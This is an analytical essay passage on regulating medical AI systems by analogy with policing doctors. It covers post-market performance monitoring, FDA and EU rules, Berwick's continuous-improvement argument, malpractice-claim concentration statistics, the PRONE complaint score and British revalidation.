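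Sometimes the manufacturer does not know the right answers. Eye2Gene uses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases, but these patients are few, and their genetic results can be slow to arrive and are sometimes inconclusive. Octopath, which analyses tissue slides for signs of cancer, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied noticeably from week to week, which its developers attributed to changes in the patient population. A statistical test can detect such variation but cannot determine whether it matters to patients.

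These three products took part only in workshop discussions, so they show what experts expect to be difficult, not failures in live monitoring. The TORTUS evidence is more direct because it comes from real use. Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the product's intended purpose, compared with 20% with guardrails on. This drop is hard to explain given the finding that one safeguard had no significant effect in real use, unless the other safeguard caused it, and MHRA does not reconcile the two results. Even 20% is a lot, and a note-taking product that starts suggesting diagnoses may need stricter regulation even though nobody has changed its software.

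Human review is a weaker safeguard than it looks. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, and workshop delegates worried that clinicians would check such a system less carefully as they came to trust it. Review times and edit counts might reveal this, but a clinician may also make fewer edits because the notes have improved. Using a second AI model to grade the output is cheaper, but it may miss the same errors as the first, and the MHRA reports that it is not enough alone.

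### The problem of a slightly worse instance

Critics of product monitoring can point out that incident reports reveal sudden failures but not an instance that is slightly worse than the rest. Suppose an AI tool misses 10% of strokes at most hospitals, but 13% at one where a local change has made it less accurate. If that hospital sees 1,000 strokes a year, the tool misses 130 instead of 100. Staff may report some of these, but each looks like a miss that could have happened at any hospital, and nobody can tell which 30 were caused by the local change.

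Babic and colleagues make a similar point about tools that give probabilities. If a tool estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the tool has not necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients with that estimate have the disease, the tool is badly wrong, but no one could tell that from a single report.

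The recall record fits this objection fairly well. Lin and colleagues give an example of what went wrong with each of their 40 recalled devices. The examples include flipped images, lost data, wrong doses and a scan from the wrong patient, and low sensitivity is listed only once. The large number of diagnostic errors in the study by Lee and colleagues is not clear evidence against the objection, because that category could also include sudden faults, such as a wrongly calculated measurement.

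Product regulation could use routine performance data instead of relying on incident reports. A manufacturer could collect its system's outputs and the confirmed diagnoses from every hospital, then compare the hospitals with one another, which no single hospital could do alone. An instance that misses 13% would eventually stand out from those that miss 10%, and a sequential test could check for such a difference after every case. Babic and colleagues suggest a first step, in which manufacturers would report to the FDA every three months on performance and on changes to the training data or the conditions of use.

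The main obstacle is cost. Somebody has to establish the correct diagnoses, and insurers rarely pay hospitals to monitor AI. Price cites an estimate of $90,000 to validate one kidney system and fit it into a hospital's workflow, compared with over $215,000 to develop it from scratch. The objection is therefore strong against surveillance as it works now, but weaker against product regulation as such, because a licensing board would need the same data to find the same underperforming instance.

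### Current rules in the United States and the European Union

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and how to combine human and automated monitoring. The request created no new duties for manufacturers. It came from the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, which had lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff earlier that year, according to the Reuters investigation.

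The FDA has also revised its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a device, in 2022 and again in January 2026. Under the latest version, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation. Companies whose software falls outside the device rules do not have to report its malfunctions to the FDA.

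EU medical device law requires manufacturers to collect data on safety and performance throughout a product's life. The EU AI Act of 2024 also requires them to check that high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, continue to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Manufacturers can add these checks to their existing surveillance plans.

The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, this requirement covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and other incidents are still reported under device law. The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to AI medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

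## The case for improving all systems rather than removing the worst

Licensing and product monitoring both depend on someone finding the systems that fail. Supporters of the third view think improving every system matters more than this search. In medicine, the best-known version of the argument is Donald Berwick's essay "Continuous Improvement as an Ideal in Health Care", published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1989. Berwick is a paediatrician who later ran the US agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid.

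Berwick compared two factory foremen, according to Lean Blog's *Dr. Donald Berwick* (2012). The first watches his workers, measures them and threatens to replace anyone who falls short. Berwick called the belief behind this the theory of bad apples. The frightened workers attack the inspector, distort the data or blame each other. The second foreman assumes that most people are already trying hard, and works with them to find improvements. Berwick saw signs of the first foreman's approach everywhere in health care, and doubted that any measure of people's performance was "robust enough to survive the fear of those being measured".

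Lean Blog's *Dr. Don Berwick's Timeless Blueprint for Continuous Improvement in Healthcare* (2012) quotes Berwick as saying that abolishing discipline would be naive and that regulators must still find the truly incompetent. He worried that everyone else would waste time defending themselves when they could be learning. A later review, *Interventions to address unprofessional behaviours between staff in acute care*, likewise concludes that attempts to weed out individuals can make staff less open and encourage retaliatory reports. The review covers how colleagues treat each other, so it is only indirect evidence about clinical errors.

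### A misplaced decimal point

*Good Enough?* (James, 1992) describes a 14-month-old girl who nearly died in a children's hospital. A surgeon less than two weeks into a training post there copied the dose of her heart drug, digoxin, from a bottle. He misplaced the decimal point and ordered ten times the right amount.

Hospital policy required the doctor and a nurse to calculate the digoxin dose separately, and the clerk and pharmacist to refuse any order without both calculations. The nurse didn't calculate the dose, and the clerk processed the order anyway. The pharmacist saw that the dose would take an impractical amount of liquid, so he sent adult tablets, which nurses ground up in sugar water. Three children had died of digoxin overdoses at the hospital in the previous four years, and only about 40% of digoxin orders followed the policy. The hospital put a letter of reprimand in the surgeon's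 file.

Dismissing him would have done little for the next child, because most orders would still have bypassed the check.

Berwick (1991), in *Controlling Variation in Health Care*, uses the work of Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, to distinguish failures that arise from a process from individual ones. Anyone who writes the letter "a" ten times will produce ten slightly different letters. Many small influences, such as the flow of the ink, together produce a predictable spread. These are common causes, and reducing their effect means changing the process. A special cause is more like the writer occasionally switching hands without warning. A manager who treats common causes as special ones wastes effort, like a doctor who changes a dose after every random fluctuation in a patient's temperature.

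James cites a study of about 1,800 hospitals that flagged 35 for high death rates after heart attacks. Its lead researcher estimated that about 20 hospitals could have been flagged by chance alone.

Shewhart's theory is still compatible with looking for outliers. He wanted engineers to find special causes and remove them, and an incompetent surgeon could well be one. But the surgeon who comes last isn't necessarily incompetent, because someone has to come last even when every surgeon is competent.

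### Removing the worst or raising the average

Suppose that doctors' quality follows a bell curve, with an average score of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures spread, and here it means that about two-thirds of doctors score between 60 and 80. A regulator now removes the worst 2.5%, which is everyone below about 50. In standard deviations, the average rises by

φ(1.96) / 0.975 ≈ 0.058 / 0.975 ≈ 0.06,

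where φ(1.96) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. The average score therefore goes from 70 to 70.6, and a training course that adds one point to every doctor's score does more. Removing the worst 5% adds only 1.1 points. James puts the gain from removing 5% at roughly 5% of the average, which is too generous unless doctors vary much more than in this example.

Only the removed doctors' patients benefit, which the average does not show. The removed doctors scored about 47, and their patients move to doctors who score 24 points higher.

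The calculation also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the drop in quality, but it may rise much faster. Suppose harm multiplies by a factor *k* for each standard deviation that quality drops. The worst 2.5% of doctors then cause a share of all harm equal to Φ(ln *k* − 1.96), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a given point. The table compares removing these doctors and giving their patients to the others with improving everyone by 0.2 standard deviations, or two points.

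| Harm with each standard deviation lost | Share of harm from the worst 2.5% | Fall in harm if they leave | Fall in harm if everyone improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| Triples | 19% | 17% | 20% |
| Rises fivefold | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| Rises tenfold | 63% | 62% | 37% |

General improvement prevents more harm than removal in the first two rows and less in the last two. So the argument depends on how concentrated harm is, which researchers can estimate from malpractice claims. It also depends on how well the regulator can find the worst doctors. If it finds only half of them, removal in the fivefold case prevents about 17% of the harm, which is less than general improvement prevents.

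Improving care across the board can produce large gains. James describes 14 intensive-care specialists who wrote a detailed protocol for ventilating patients with severe lung failure. Whenever a doctor departed from it, the team discussed that step at its next meeting, starting from the assumption that the protocol was wrong. Survival rose from under 10% among earlier patients to over 40%, though other advances in care may explain part of the gain.

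James also claims that improvement deals with bad doctors along the way, because poor performers stand out once everyone else is better, and most then change. His evidence is that the improvement team at Intermountain Health Care found no "bad apples" among more than 2,000 doctors. This is doubtful, because if even 1% of doctors are dangerous, there should have been about 20 in that group, and a team that wasn't looking for them could have missed them.

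### One correction for every copy

Because one correction can reach every copy of an AI system, the third view is stronger for AI than it ever was for medicine.

Suppose the seven instances of one fine-tuned model from the earlier example each handle 10,000 cases a year. A fault in the base model causes 20 harmful errors a year in each instance, and badly worded instructions at one hospital cause another 30 there. That hospital stands out, with 50 errors against 20 at each of the others. Fixing its instructions would prevent 30 errors a year, but fixing the base model would prevent 140. To find the shared fault, somebody has to compare the instances' answers with confirmed diagnoses or with a different model's answers.

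The companies that make software have reasons to hide its mistakes, even though the software itself can't be frightened into hiding them. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) points out that a manufacturer that asks the FDA to approve an update signals that its current product is deficient. If the agency then refuses or delays, the manufacturer is left selling a product whose weakness it has just revealed. It may therefore prefer not to update. Predetermined change control plans reduce this problem, but only for changes that the manufacturer foresaw.

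### Where central correction falls short

A shared fault harms patients at every hospital that uses the system until somebody finds it. If the seven hospitals had used seven unrelated systems, the fault would probably have affected only one of them, and comparing that hospital with the others would have helped to expose it. The correction can also introduce a new fault, which reaches every hospital just as quickly. The developer can try the new version at one hospital first, but patients at the other six have to wait longer for the correction.

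Central correction works only if the developer controls the copies. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can release a corrected file, but they cannot change or delete the copies that other people already have. A company that fine-tuned the old version has to fine-tune the new one and test the result. If that company has closed or lost interest, its customers may keep running the faulty variant for years.

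Faults that belong to one site, such as the badly worded instructions, need a local repair.

### The tool, the user and the setting

Many failures come from the way people use a system, and a better model may not prevent them. In the early 2000s, Medicare encouraged doctors to use programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* later found that doctors did no better with the programs, and in some ways did worse. Gerke and colleagues attribute this to how doctors interacted with the software. Finding and withdrawing the worst copies would not have helped much, because doctors everywhere used the programs in similar ways.

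A better model could even make care worse. Gerke and colleagues discuss an FDA example of software that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen, and alerts staff when the patient is about to become unstable. A new version gives the alert 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. But staff who respond to the earlier alert may find a patient who still seems well, and after a few such visits they may start to ignore the alerts. Testing the software on recorded data would not reveal this.

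A regulator might approve a system because doctors can overrule it, but doctors will rarely do so if insurers pay only for the treatment the system recommends.

Gerke and colleagues conclude that regulators should assess the tool, its users and the setting as a whole system. In the fullest version, a regulator would authorise an AI product for one hospital at a time, possibly for named and trained users, after examining staffing, workflow, insurers' rules and local liability law. Britain does something similar for mitochondrial replacement, a fertility technique that prevents some inherited diseases. The fertility regulator licenses each clinic to perform it and then approves each patient's treatment.

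They think full system regulation is out of reach because regulators lack the expertise, money and political support, and cannot control how people behave. They suggest smaller steps, such as testing products with real clinical teams, inspecting how hospitals use them and requiring training. The FDA has already required a training programme for IDx-DR, which screens eye images for damage from diabetes.

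The system view supports only part of the case for general improvement. It explains why removing bad instances often misses the cause of harm, but authorising each hospital separately would resemble Bergman's licence more than central correction. The view also leads Gerke and colleagues to the odd suggestion that a more autonomous system may be more predictable, because its results depend less on how people react to it.

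### When somebody still has to be stopped

Berwick's essay was so influential that many reformers stopped discussing problem doctors. He wrote in 1990 that peer review and discipline still had a place, but far fewer people cited that paper. Other doctors have since argued that medicine went too far.

Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, describes a 36-year-old man who hit his head playing basketball and developed a worsening headache and vertigo. His rural hospital had no brain scanner, and a doctor there twice asked a neurologist at a larger hospital to accept him, but the neurologist refused both times. Another doctor at the larger hospital eventually took the patient. The neurologist still would not come in to see him as he deteriorated overnight, and he had died of a stroke by morning. Better rules on transfers might have saved him, but Wachter regards the neurologist's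 refusal to come in as a personal failing.

Wachter accepts that most errors come from good people trying their best, but he thinks "no blame" is the wrong response to clinicians who are incompetent, habitually careless or unwilling to follow reasonable safety rules. In The Health Care Blog's *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (2009), he complains that his hospital would suspend him for not signing paperwork but would do nothing if he didn't clean his hands for five years. He and Peter Pronovost would penalise people who keep ignoring a safety practice, but only after making sure that the evidence for it is strong, that staff know about it and that it is easy to follow.

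The "substitution test", used to decide when to blame a clinician, also works for AI. Investigators ask whether someone with similar training would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. With AI, they can give the same case to other systems. If only the original system fails, the fault probably lies in that system. The comparison should include systems built on different base models, since copies of the same model share its faults.

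A hospital can also stop using an AI system without first establishing blame. The system cannot be reckless or lose its livelihood, so the hospital can switch it off just because it is dangerous. Any blame belongs to those responsible, such as a manufacturer that knew about a fault and kept selling the product.

The best evidence that removing bad doctors can save lives comes from California's prisons, where a court found medical care so poor that it put the service under outside control. Hill, Martelli and Kuo (2018), in *A case for revisiting peer review*, compared death rates with the dates of the reforms. The state began testing doctors' competence in 2005, and from June 2005 to July 2007 a review committee took action against 56 of them. Age-adjusted deaths from natural causes fell 23%, from 138.7 per 100,000 prisoners a year in 1998–2006 to 106.4 in 2007–2009. Most of the programmes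 to improve care in general did not start in earnest until 2008. The result surprised Hill, who had helped to lead the reforms and had criticised the pursuit of bad doctors.

The timing is good evidence against the claim that removal never works, but the prisons are a poor guide to ordinary medicine. They had fewer than 300 filled posts for doctors, so the committee acted against about one doctor for every five posts, far more than the worst 2.5%. As well as removing the worst doctors, the prisons improved the average by raising salaries and recruiting better-qualified doctors.

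Dismissal did not necessarily end the danger either. Hill and colleagues found that far more doctors lost their prison jobs than lost their licences, and think most of them probably practised elsewhere afterwards. A hospital that switches off a faulty AI instance may likewise protect only its own patients if other hospitals run the same variant.

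## Whether harm is concentrated in a few identifiable doctors

Most evidence on whether a few identifiable doctors cause much of the harm comes from malpractice payments and patients' complaints, because those records identify the doctor.

### One per cent of doctors, a third of the payments

The best-known figures come from *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016). It found 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 physicians reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank from 2005 through 2014. About 1% of all US physicians accounted for 32% of the claims. Among physicians with any paid claim, 84% had only one. The 4% with three or more accounted for 12% of all paid claims.

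Almost a third of these cases involved a death and another 54% a serious physical injury, according to Stanford Law School. Only 3% were decided by a court verdict, and the rest were settled.

A doctor's own record was the best predictor of another paid claim. Compared with doctors who had one paid claim, those with two had almost twice the risk of another, those with three had three times the risk, and those with six or more had over 12 times the risk. Physician's Weekly reports that doctors had a 24% chance of another paid claim within two years of their third, and a 62% chance within two years of their sixth.

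Among doctors with at least one paid claim, neurosurgeons had a 16% chance of another within two years, compared with 5% for psychiatrists. Men had a 38% higher risk than women, and doctors under 35 had about a third of the risk of older colleagues, according to Running Hospital's *A canary in the coal mine?* (2016).

### How much of this is luck

Some concentration of paid claims would appear even if every doctor were equally good, so the 32% figure is less damning than it sounds. Paid claims are so rare that most doctors have none in ten years. A doctor with two therefore ranks near the top, and some doctors will have two through bad luck.

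The study counted 915,564 active physicians, according to The Hospitalist's *Study: Pay one malpractice claim, expect second*. The average number of paid claims per physician is therefore λ = 66,426 / 915,564 ≈ 0.073. If claims fell on physicians at random, the share of physicians with exactly *n* claims would follow the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events:

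*P*(*n*) = e^(−λ) λ^*n* / *n*!

The share of physicians with two or more claims is then 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ), or about 0.25%. These roughly 2,300 physicians would hold 7% of the claims. The top 1% contains 9,156 physicians, so the other 6,900 or so would have one claim each. By luck alone, the top 1% would therefore hold about 17% of all claims, which is about half of the 32%.

Luck does much worse at explaining long records. It would give about 55 physicians three or more claims, and the study found 2,160.

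But that calculation treats a brain surgeon and a part-time psychiatrist as equally likely to face a claim. Surgeons do riskier work, and a doctor who sees more patients has more chances to harm one. To see how much this could matter, suppose that all physicians are equally careful, but a quarter of them work in specialties with five times the claim rate of the others. Within every specialty, suppose half the physicians see three times as many patients as the other half.

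| | Luck only, all physicians alike | Luck, with different specialties and workloads | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with two or more paid claims | 2,300 | 4,500 | 8,846 |
| Three or more | 55 | 340 | 2,160 |
| Four or more | 1 | 20 | 722 |
| Share of claims held by the top 1% | 17% | 21% | 32% |

The numbers in the middle column depend on the assumptions, but differences of this size explain some of the gap and leave most of it unexplained. Research that accounts for specialty supports this. *Physicians with multiple paid medical malpractice claims* (Black, Hyman and Lerner, 2019) simulated claims that arrive at random and found that bad luck is very unlikely to explain three or more claims in five years, even for physicians in high-risk specialties in high-risk states.

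A larger follow-up, *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023), compared physicians' paid claims in 2009–2013 with those in 2014–2018. Of the physicians with no claims in the first period, 3.3% had at least one in the second. The figure was 12.4% after one claim, 22.4% after two and 37% after three or more. In separate data from Illinois, an earlier claim raised the risk about threefold in high-risk specialties and about fourfold in the others, so differences between specialties don't fully explain the pattern.

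They also tested a popular explanation among doctors for repeat claims, that lawyers target anyone who has already paid one. If so, repeat claims should be more common in the 19 states that publish doctors' claims, but they weren't.

Workload is harder to rule out. Hyman and colleagues had no data on how many patients each physician treated, and they reply that each physician serves as his or her own control. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a surgeon who operates twice as often as her colleagues probably does so in both periods, and would have more claims in both even if she were no worse than they are.

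### Most outliers look better the next time

A record of three claims in five years usually reflects both a higher risk and some bad luck. Only the risk tends to last, so a group chosen for extreme results will on average have less extreme results when measured again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In national figures, the 1,214 physicians with three or more paid claims in 2009–2013 averaged 3.8 each. Over the next five years, 63% of them had none, and the group averaged about 0.6. That was still about 13 times the average for all physicians, so the group was riskier, but far less so than its earlier record suggested. Departures from practice also explain some of the drop, because physicians with paid claims leave at somewhat higher rates and the study had no data on who had left.

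Regression to the mean can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. If a regulator had sent all 1,214 doctors on a retraining course in 2013, the course would have appeared to cut claims by more than 80%, even if it had taught them nothing.

The same data show that outliers are easier to identify afterwards than to predict. If a regulator had removed every physician with two or more paid claims in the five years to the end of 2013, it would have removed 5,403 people, about 0.6% of the profession. These physicians had accounted for 27% of the claims in that period, but they accounted for only 5% to 8% of the claims in 2014–2018. (This is a range because the published table groups together everyone with three or more later claims.) Of the physicians who had a paid claim in 2014–2018, 83% had had none in the previous five years.

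*Doctors With Multiple Malpractice Claims, Disciplinary Actions, and Complaints* (Studdert, 2017) uses an example from psychiatry to show that a strong risk factor can still be a poor way to pick out individuals. People who die by suicide are much more likely than others to have been depressed, but nobody can accurately predict suicide from a history of depression, because depression is common and suicide is very rare.

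### Is harm concentrated enough to favour removal?

The earlier comparison between removing the worst 2.5% of doctors and improving everyone by 0.2 standard deviations depended on *k*, the factor by which harm multiplies with each standard deviation drop in quality. The claims data give a rough estimate of *k* if claims are used as a proxy for harm.

A ratio can test whether physicians differ in more than luck. The numerator is the average, across all physicians, of each one's first-period claims multiplied by their second-period claims. The denominator is the product of the two periods' average claims. If physicians differed only in luck, the ratio would be about 1, because luck in one period is unrelated to luck in the next. In the data from Hyman and colleagues, it is about 5. Under the earlier model, this ratio equals e^((ln *k*)²), which gives *k* ≈ 3.6. At that value, removal and general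 improvement each prevent about 23% of the harm, so this estimate favors neither view.

However, in that estimate a busy neurosurgeon's extra claims count as a sign of poor quality. The differences in specialty and workload assumed in the table above would alone produce a ratio of about 2.2. Dividing out these differences leaves a *k* of about 2.5, at which removal prevents 13% of the harm and general improvement prevents 17%. The 13% overstates what removal would achieve, because it assumes that the regulator knows exactly who the worst 2.5% of doctors are.

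These numbers are rough and would change with a different guess about workloads. But they suggest that harm in ordinary medicine is concentrated enough to justify looking for dangerous doctors, though removing those doctors could not replace Berwick's kind of improvement.

### Complaints in Australia

Complaints are far more common than malpractice payments, so they give more information about each doctor. In Australia, a patient can complain to a state commission for free and without a lawyer. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) covers 18,907 such complaints, made against 11,148 doctors between 2000 and 2011. Three percent of all practising doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints, and 1% accounted for a quarter.

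Luck explains less of the concentration here. About a fifth of doctors had at least one complaint, and those doctors averaged two each. If the same number of complaints had been spread at random across all doctors, the 3% of doctors with the most complaints would have received less than a fifth of the total.

Repeat complaints were also more predictable than repeat claims. A doctor with a third complaint had a 57% chance of another within two years, and a doctor with a fifth had a 79% chance. Doctors with ten or more had a 97% chance of another within one year. Restricting the analysis to more serious complaints gave very similar results. Like the American research, though, the study by Bismark and colleagues did not measure how many patients each doctor saw.

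By the time a doctor has enough complaints to stand out, many patients have probably been harmed, so a regulator would want to act sooner.

### The PRONE score

The same group then built a tool to help regulators act sooner. *The PRONE score* (Spittal, Bismark and Studdert, 2015) estimates a doctor's risk of another complaint within two years from four facts that a regulator usually has: the doctor's specialty, the doctor's sex, the number of complaints so far and the time since the last one. Each adds points, up to a total of 21. For instance, a male plastic surgeon who receives a third complaint within six months of his second scores 12, with two points for his sex, six for his specialty, two for the number of complaints and two for the short gap.

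The c-statistic is the usual measure of accuracy for such a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that led to another complaint had a higher score than a randomly chosen case that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. PRONE's c-statistic was 0.70, which is moderate. Counting previous complaints alone gave 0.66, so the other three facts added little.

The practical implications depend on the cut-off score. Spittal and colleagues suggest three cut-offs, with harsher measures for higher scores. The last column is calculated from their published counts.

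| Score | Possible response | Repeat complaints it would catch | Other cases it would flag | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Letter warning of the risk | 94% | 81% | 36% |
| 5 or more | Compulsory course | 69% | 42% | 45% |
| 12 or more | Referral to the medical board | 13% | 1% | 82% |

A regulator cannot have a list of doctors likely to get another complaint that is both mostly right and mostly complete. At the highest cut-off, about four in five flagged doctors do get another complaint, but the list misses 87% of the repeat cases. The lowest cut-off catches nearly all the repeat cases, but only because it flags nearly every doctor.

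The score also raises a problem of fairness. The plastic surgeon in the example gets eight of his 12 points for being a man and a plastic surgeon, and only four for patients' complaints. That may be acceptable for deciding which files to read first, but it would be a poor reason to restrict his licence.

A later version of the score covers all registered health professions. Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2019), in *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, built it using the records of 70% of 715,415 practitioners and tested it on the rest. It adds the subject of earlier complaints and adjusts for average working hours in each specialty. Complaints about substance use, dishonesty or a practitioner's mental health were especially strong predictors of further complaints.

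Of the doctors flagged, 93% had another complaint within two years, but only 17.6% of the doctors who had another complaint had been flagged. The 93% may be too high. Doctors were flagged at 30 points or more, and the same paper's survival curves put the two-year risk at about 54% for scores of 30 to 34 and about 90% for higher scores. The combined risk for these two groups can't exceed about 90%, although the curves cover all professions, not just doctors.

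The score failed for nurses and midwives, about whom complaints were rare. Only 5.7% of flagged nurses and 5.2% of flagged midwives had another complaint. Spittal and colleagues conclude that prediction works only when the rate of complaints is reasonably high. A version for pharmacists, described in *Grading pharmacists’ risk of complaints to a regulator*, gives up to 34 of its 98 points for the number of earlier complaints.

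Australia's regulator commissioned the 2019 research, but the tool's developer said in AusDoc's *Doctor complaint risk calculator ‘not for pre-emptive AHPRA strikes’* that nobody should use it to launch investigations before a complaint arrives. He thinks it is best suited to sorting complaints already received.

### What claims and complaints miss

All of these studies predict claims or complaints rather than harm. Hyman and colleagues note that only a small percentage of medical errors lead to a claim. *High and low-risk specialties experience with the U.S. medical malpractice system* reports that most claims are withdrawn or dismissed, whatever the specialty.

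A record with no paid claims is weak evidence that a doctor is safe. Suppose that one injury in 50 leads to a payment. A doctor who injures ten patients in a decade, when a typical colleague injures one, would still have an 82% chance of having no paid claims. Many dangerous doctors would therefore be missing from the 1% with the most paid claims, which may partly explain why most future claims are against doctors with no recent ones.

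A paid claim is better evidence of negligence than the lack of one is of good care. Earlier research cited by Hyman and colleagues found that a substantial majority of paid claims reflect probable negligence. But insurers sometimes settle weak cases because fighting them would cost more, and such settlements could make up a large share of the paid claims against a very skilled doctor, who makes few real mistakes.

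Complaints can depend on a doctor's manner as well as skill. In the Australian data, 61% of complaints concerned clinical care and 23% concerned communication, and the commissions generally don't rule on whether a complaint is justified. Complaints could therefore be more concentrated than harm if a few unpleasant doctors draw most of them, or less concentrated if patients forgive dangerous doctors they like.

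Patients' online reviews do little to identify doctors with poor records. In *Even One Paid Malpractice Claim Predicts More in the Future*, Hyman describes comparing reviews of doctors who had several paid malpractice claims and disciplinary sanctions with reviews of similar doctors who had clean records, and finding not much difference.

Studdert calls claims, complaints and disciplinary actions "blunt measures". He wants researchers to check how well they match more sensitive measures of a doctor's quality, such as a surgeon's complication rate. Until someone does this on a large scale, the safest reading is that a long record of claims or complaints is a good reason to look closely at a doctor, but that we can conclude very little from a short one.

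### The data that AI overseers would need

To find out whether a few AI instances cause most of the harm, an overseer would need a list of incidents, each linked to the instance involved and the version it was running at the time. The overseer would also need to know how many cases each instance had handled and roughly how difficult they were. Without the number of cases, the overseer would mostly identify the instances in the busiest hospitals. For example, if two instances each make one serious error per 5,000 cases, the one that handles 50,000 cases a year will have about ten incidents a year, and the one that handles 5,000 will have about one.

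Counting cases should be much easier for AI than for doctors, because software can log every request. An instance may also handle far more cases than any doctor, so luck would distort its record less. But each update may make that record out of date, and the designers of a score like PRONE would have to decide how much of it to use.

Incidents are harder to count, because many errors go unnoticed or unreported, and a hospital with careful staff would look worse than one where nobody checks. Complaints about doctors have the same problem, but an injured patient at least knows the doctor's name. A patient may not know that an AI system was involved, let alone which version.

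No public dataset appears to combine incident reports with the number of cases each instance of an AI system has handled. The nearest is the FDA's MAUDE database, but it lacks case counts and locations, so nobody can use it to compare hospitals. Hosts and hospitals may hold the logs, and manufacturers hold most of the incident reports, but nobody has a duty to combine the two. The quarterly performance reports that Babic and colleagues propose could do so if manufacturers had to list incidents and case counts separately for each instance.

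## Whether retesting finds dangerous doctors or AI systems

Most malpractice payments involve doctors with no other recent payments, so a regulator that relies on past records will miss most of the doctors involved in future payments. Retesting could in principle find some of these doctors earlier, because it checks every doctor. Britain and the United States have both tried it on a large scale.

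Retesting can aim to raise the average standard, document that doctors are competent, or find the few who are dangerous. People easily mistake success at one of these aims for success at another.

### British revalidation has no failing grade

When a British doctor is due for revalidation, the responsible officer considers the yearly appraisals alongside the employer's records of complaints and incidents. The officer can then recommend revalidation, ask for a deferral or report that the doctor is not taking part. Walshe, Boyd and colleagues (2017) point out in *Implementing medical revalidation in the United Kingdom* that none of these options covers a doctor who takes part but performs badly. An officer worried about a doctor's performance has to use the GMC's disciplinary process, which is older than revalidation. In their survey of 374 responsible officers, 28% had recommended revalidation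 for a doctor they still had concerns about.

By the end of November 2017, the GMC had revalidated 184,101 doctors and withdrawn 3,840 licences from doctors who had failed to take part. Doing badly at revalidation is not enough by itself for a doctor to lose a licence.

### What the appraisals found

The General Medical Council (GMC) commissioned a research group called UMbRELLA to evaluate the scheme. Between 2015 and 2017 the group analysed records on nearly 281,000 doctors, ran eight surveys with over 85,000 participants and recorded 44 appraisals. The final report, which the GMC published in 2018, is fairly encouraging about the average doctor. In the main survey, 42% of doctors who had been through an appraisal said the latest one had led them to change something. Most of these changes concerned further training, but some were clinical. One orthopaedic surgeon adjusted a technique and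 reported less blood loss.

These are doctors' own accounts, and only 16% of those invited to the survey responded, according to *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016), a news item from the medical defence organisation MDDUS. Doctors who liked their appraisals may have been more willing to answer.

About 96% of deferrals were for missing evidence, and deferrals include routine date changes after parental leave or a delay in a trainee's course, so a deferral usually isn't a warning sign. These reasons probably explain much of the difference between groups of doctors. The odds of deferral were 3.4 times as high for trainees as for qualified specialists, twice as high for doctors under 30 as for those in their forties, and 17% lower for men than for women. The same reasons don't obviously explain why the odds were 69% higher for Black doctors than for white doctors, which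 the researchers thought needed further study.

Doctors whom the GMC had investigated after a complaint from outside the workplace had 29% higher odds than other doctors of being revalidated rather than deferred for missing evidence. When the investigation followed a referral from the employer, the odds were about half those of other doctors. Revalidation decisions seem to depend mainly on what the employer already knows.

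Appraisers who answered the survey had appraised 30,536 doctors in a year, and they passed on concerns about 1.7% of them. They had concerns about another 5.2% that they did not pass on, and mostly resolved these during the appraisal. The most common reason for concern was that the doctor did not reflect enough on their own practice, according to the GMC's *Shaping the future of medical revalidation interim report*. That may matter, but it does not show that the doctor was dangerous.

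The UMbRELLA finding that earlier detection had not reduced employers' referrals is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Finding more dangerous doctors should increase referrals and dealing with problems sooner should reduce them, so referrals could stay level even if revalidation did both. In the survey by Walshe and colleagues, 34% of responsible officers said that more cases of concern had come to light since revalidation began, and 3% said that fewer had. (UMbRELLA gives the first figure as 15.8%, apparently because it divides the same answers by everyone invited to the survey.) But responsible officers run the system, so they may be inclined to think it works.

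### Patients did no better

Hospital records provide a harder test. *Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England* (Archer, Bloor and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of patients treated between 2008 and 2015 for six conditions or procedures, including heart attacks, hip fractures and bypass surgery. Consultants (senior hospital doctors) went through revalidation on different dates, so the researchers could separate any change around each consultant's date from the general improvement in care.

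The study found that retesting had no effect on the quality of care, measured mainly by deaths and readmissions, even among consultants who had performed poorly in 2008–2010, whom it should help most. But the study could have missed a modest benefit. For nearly every outcome, differences between doctors and hospitals accounted for at most 11% of the variation, so even a real improvement in the doctors would be hard to detect.

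The same project reviewed about 100 closed cases of concern about general practitioners. Most concerns in primary care started with a patient's complaint, and very few with an appraisal. Investigators quite often found further problems once they began looking, which suggests that many go unnoticed when nobody complains. About half of the cases closed with a recommendation to discuss the matter at the doctor's next appraisal, but nobody checked whether that happened.

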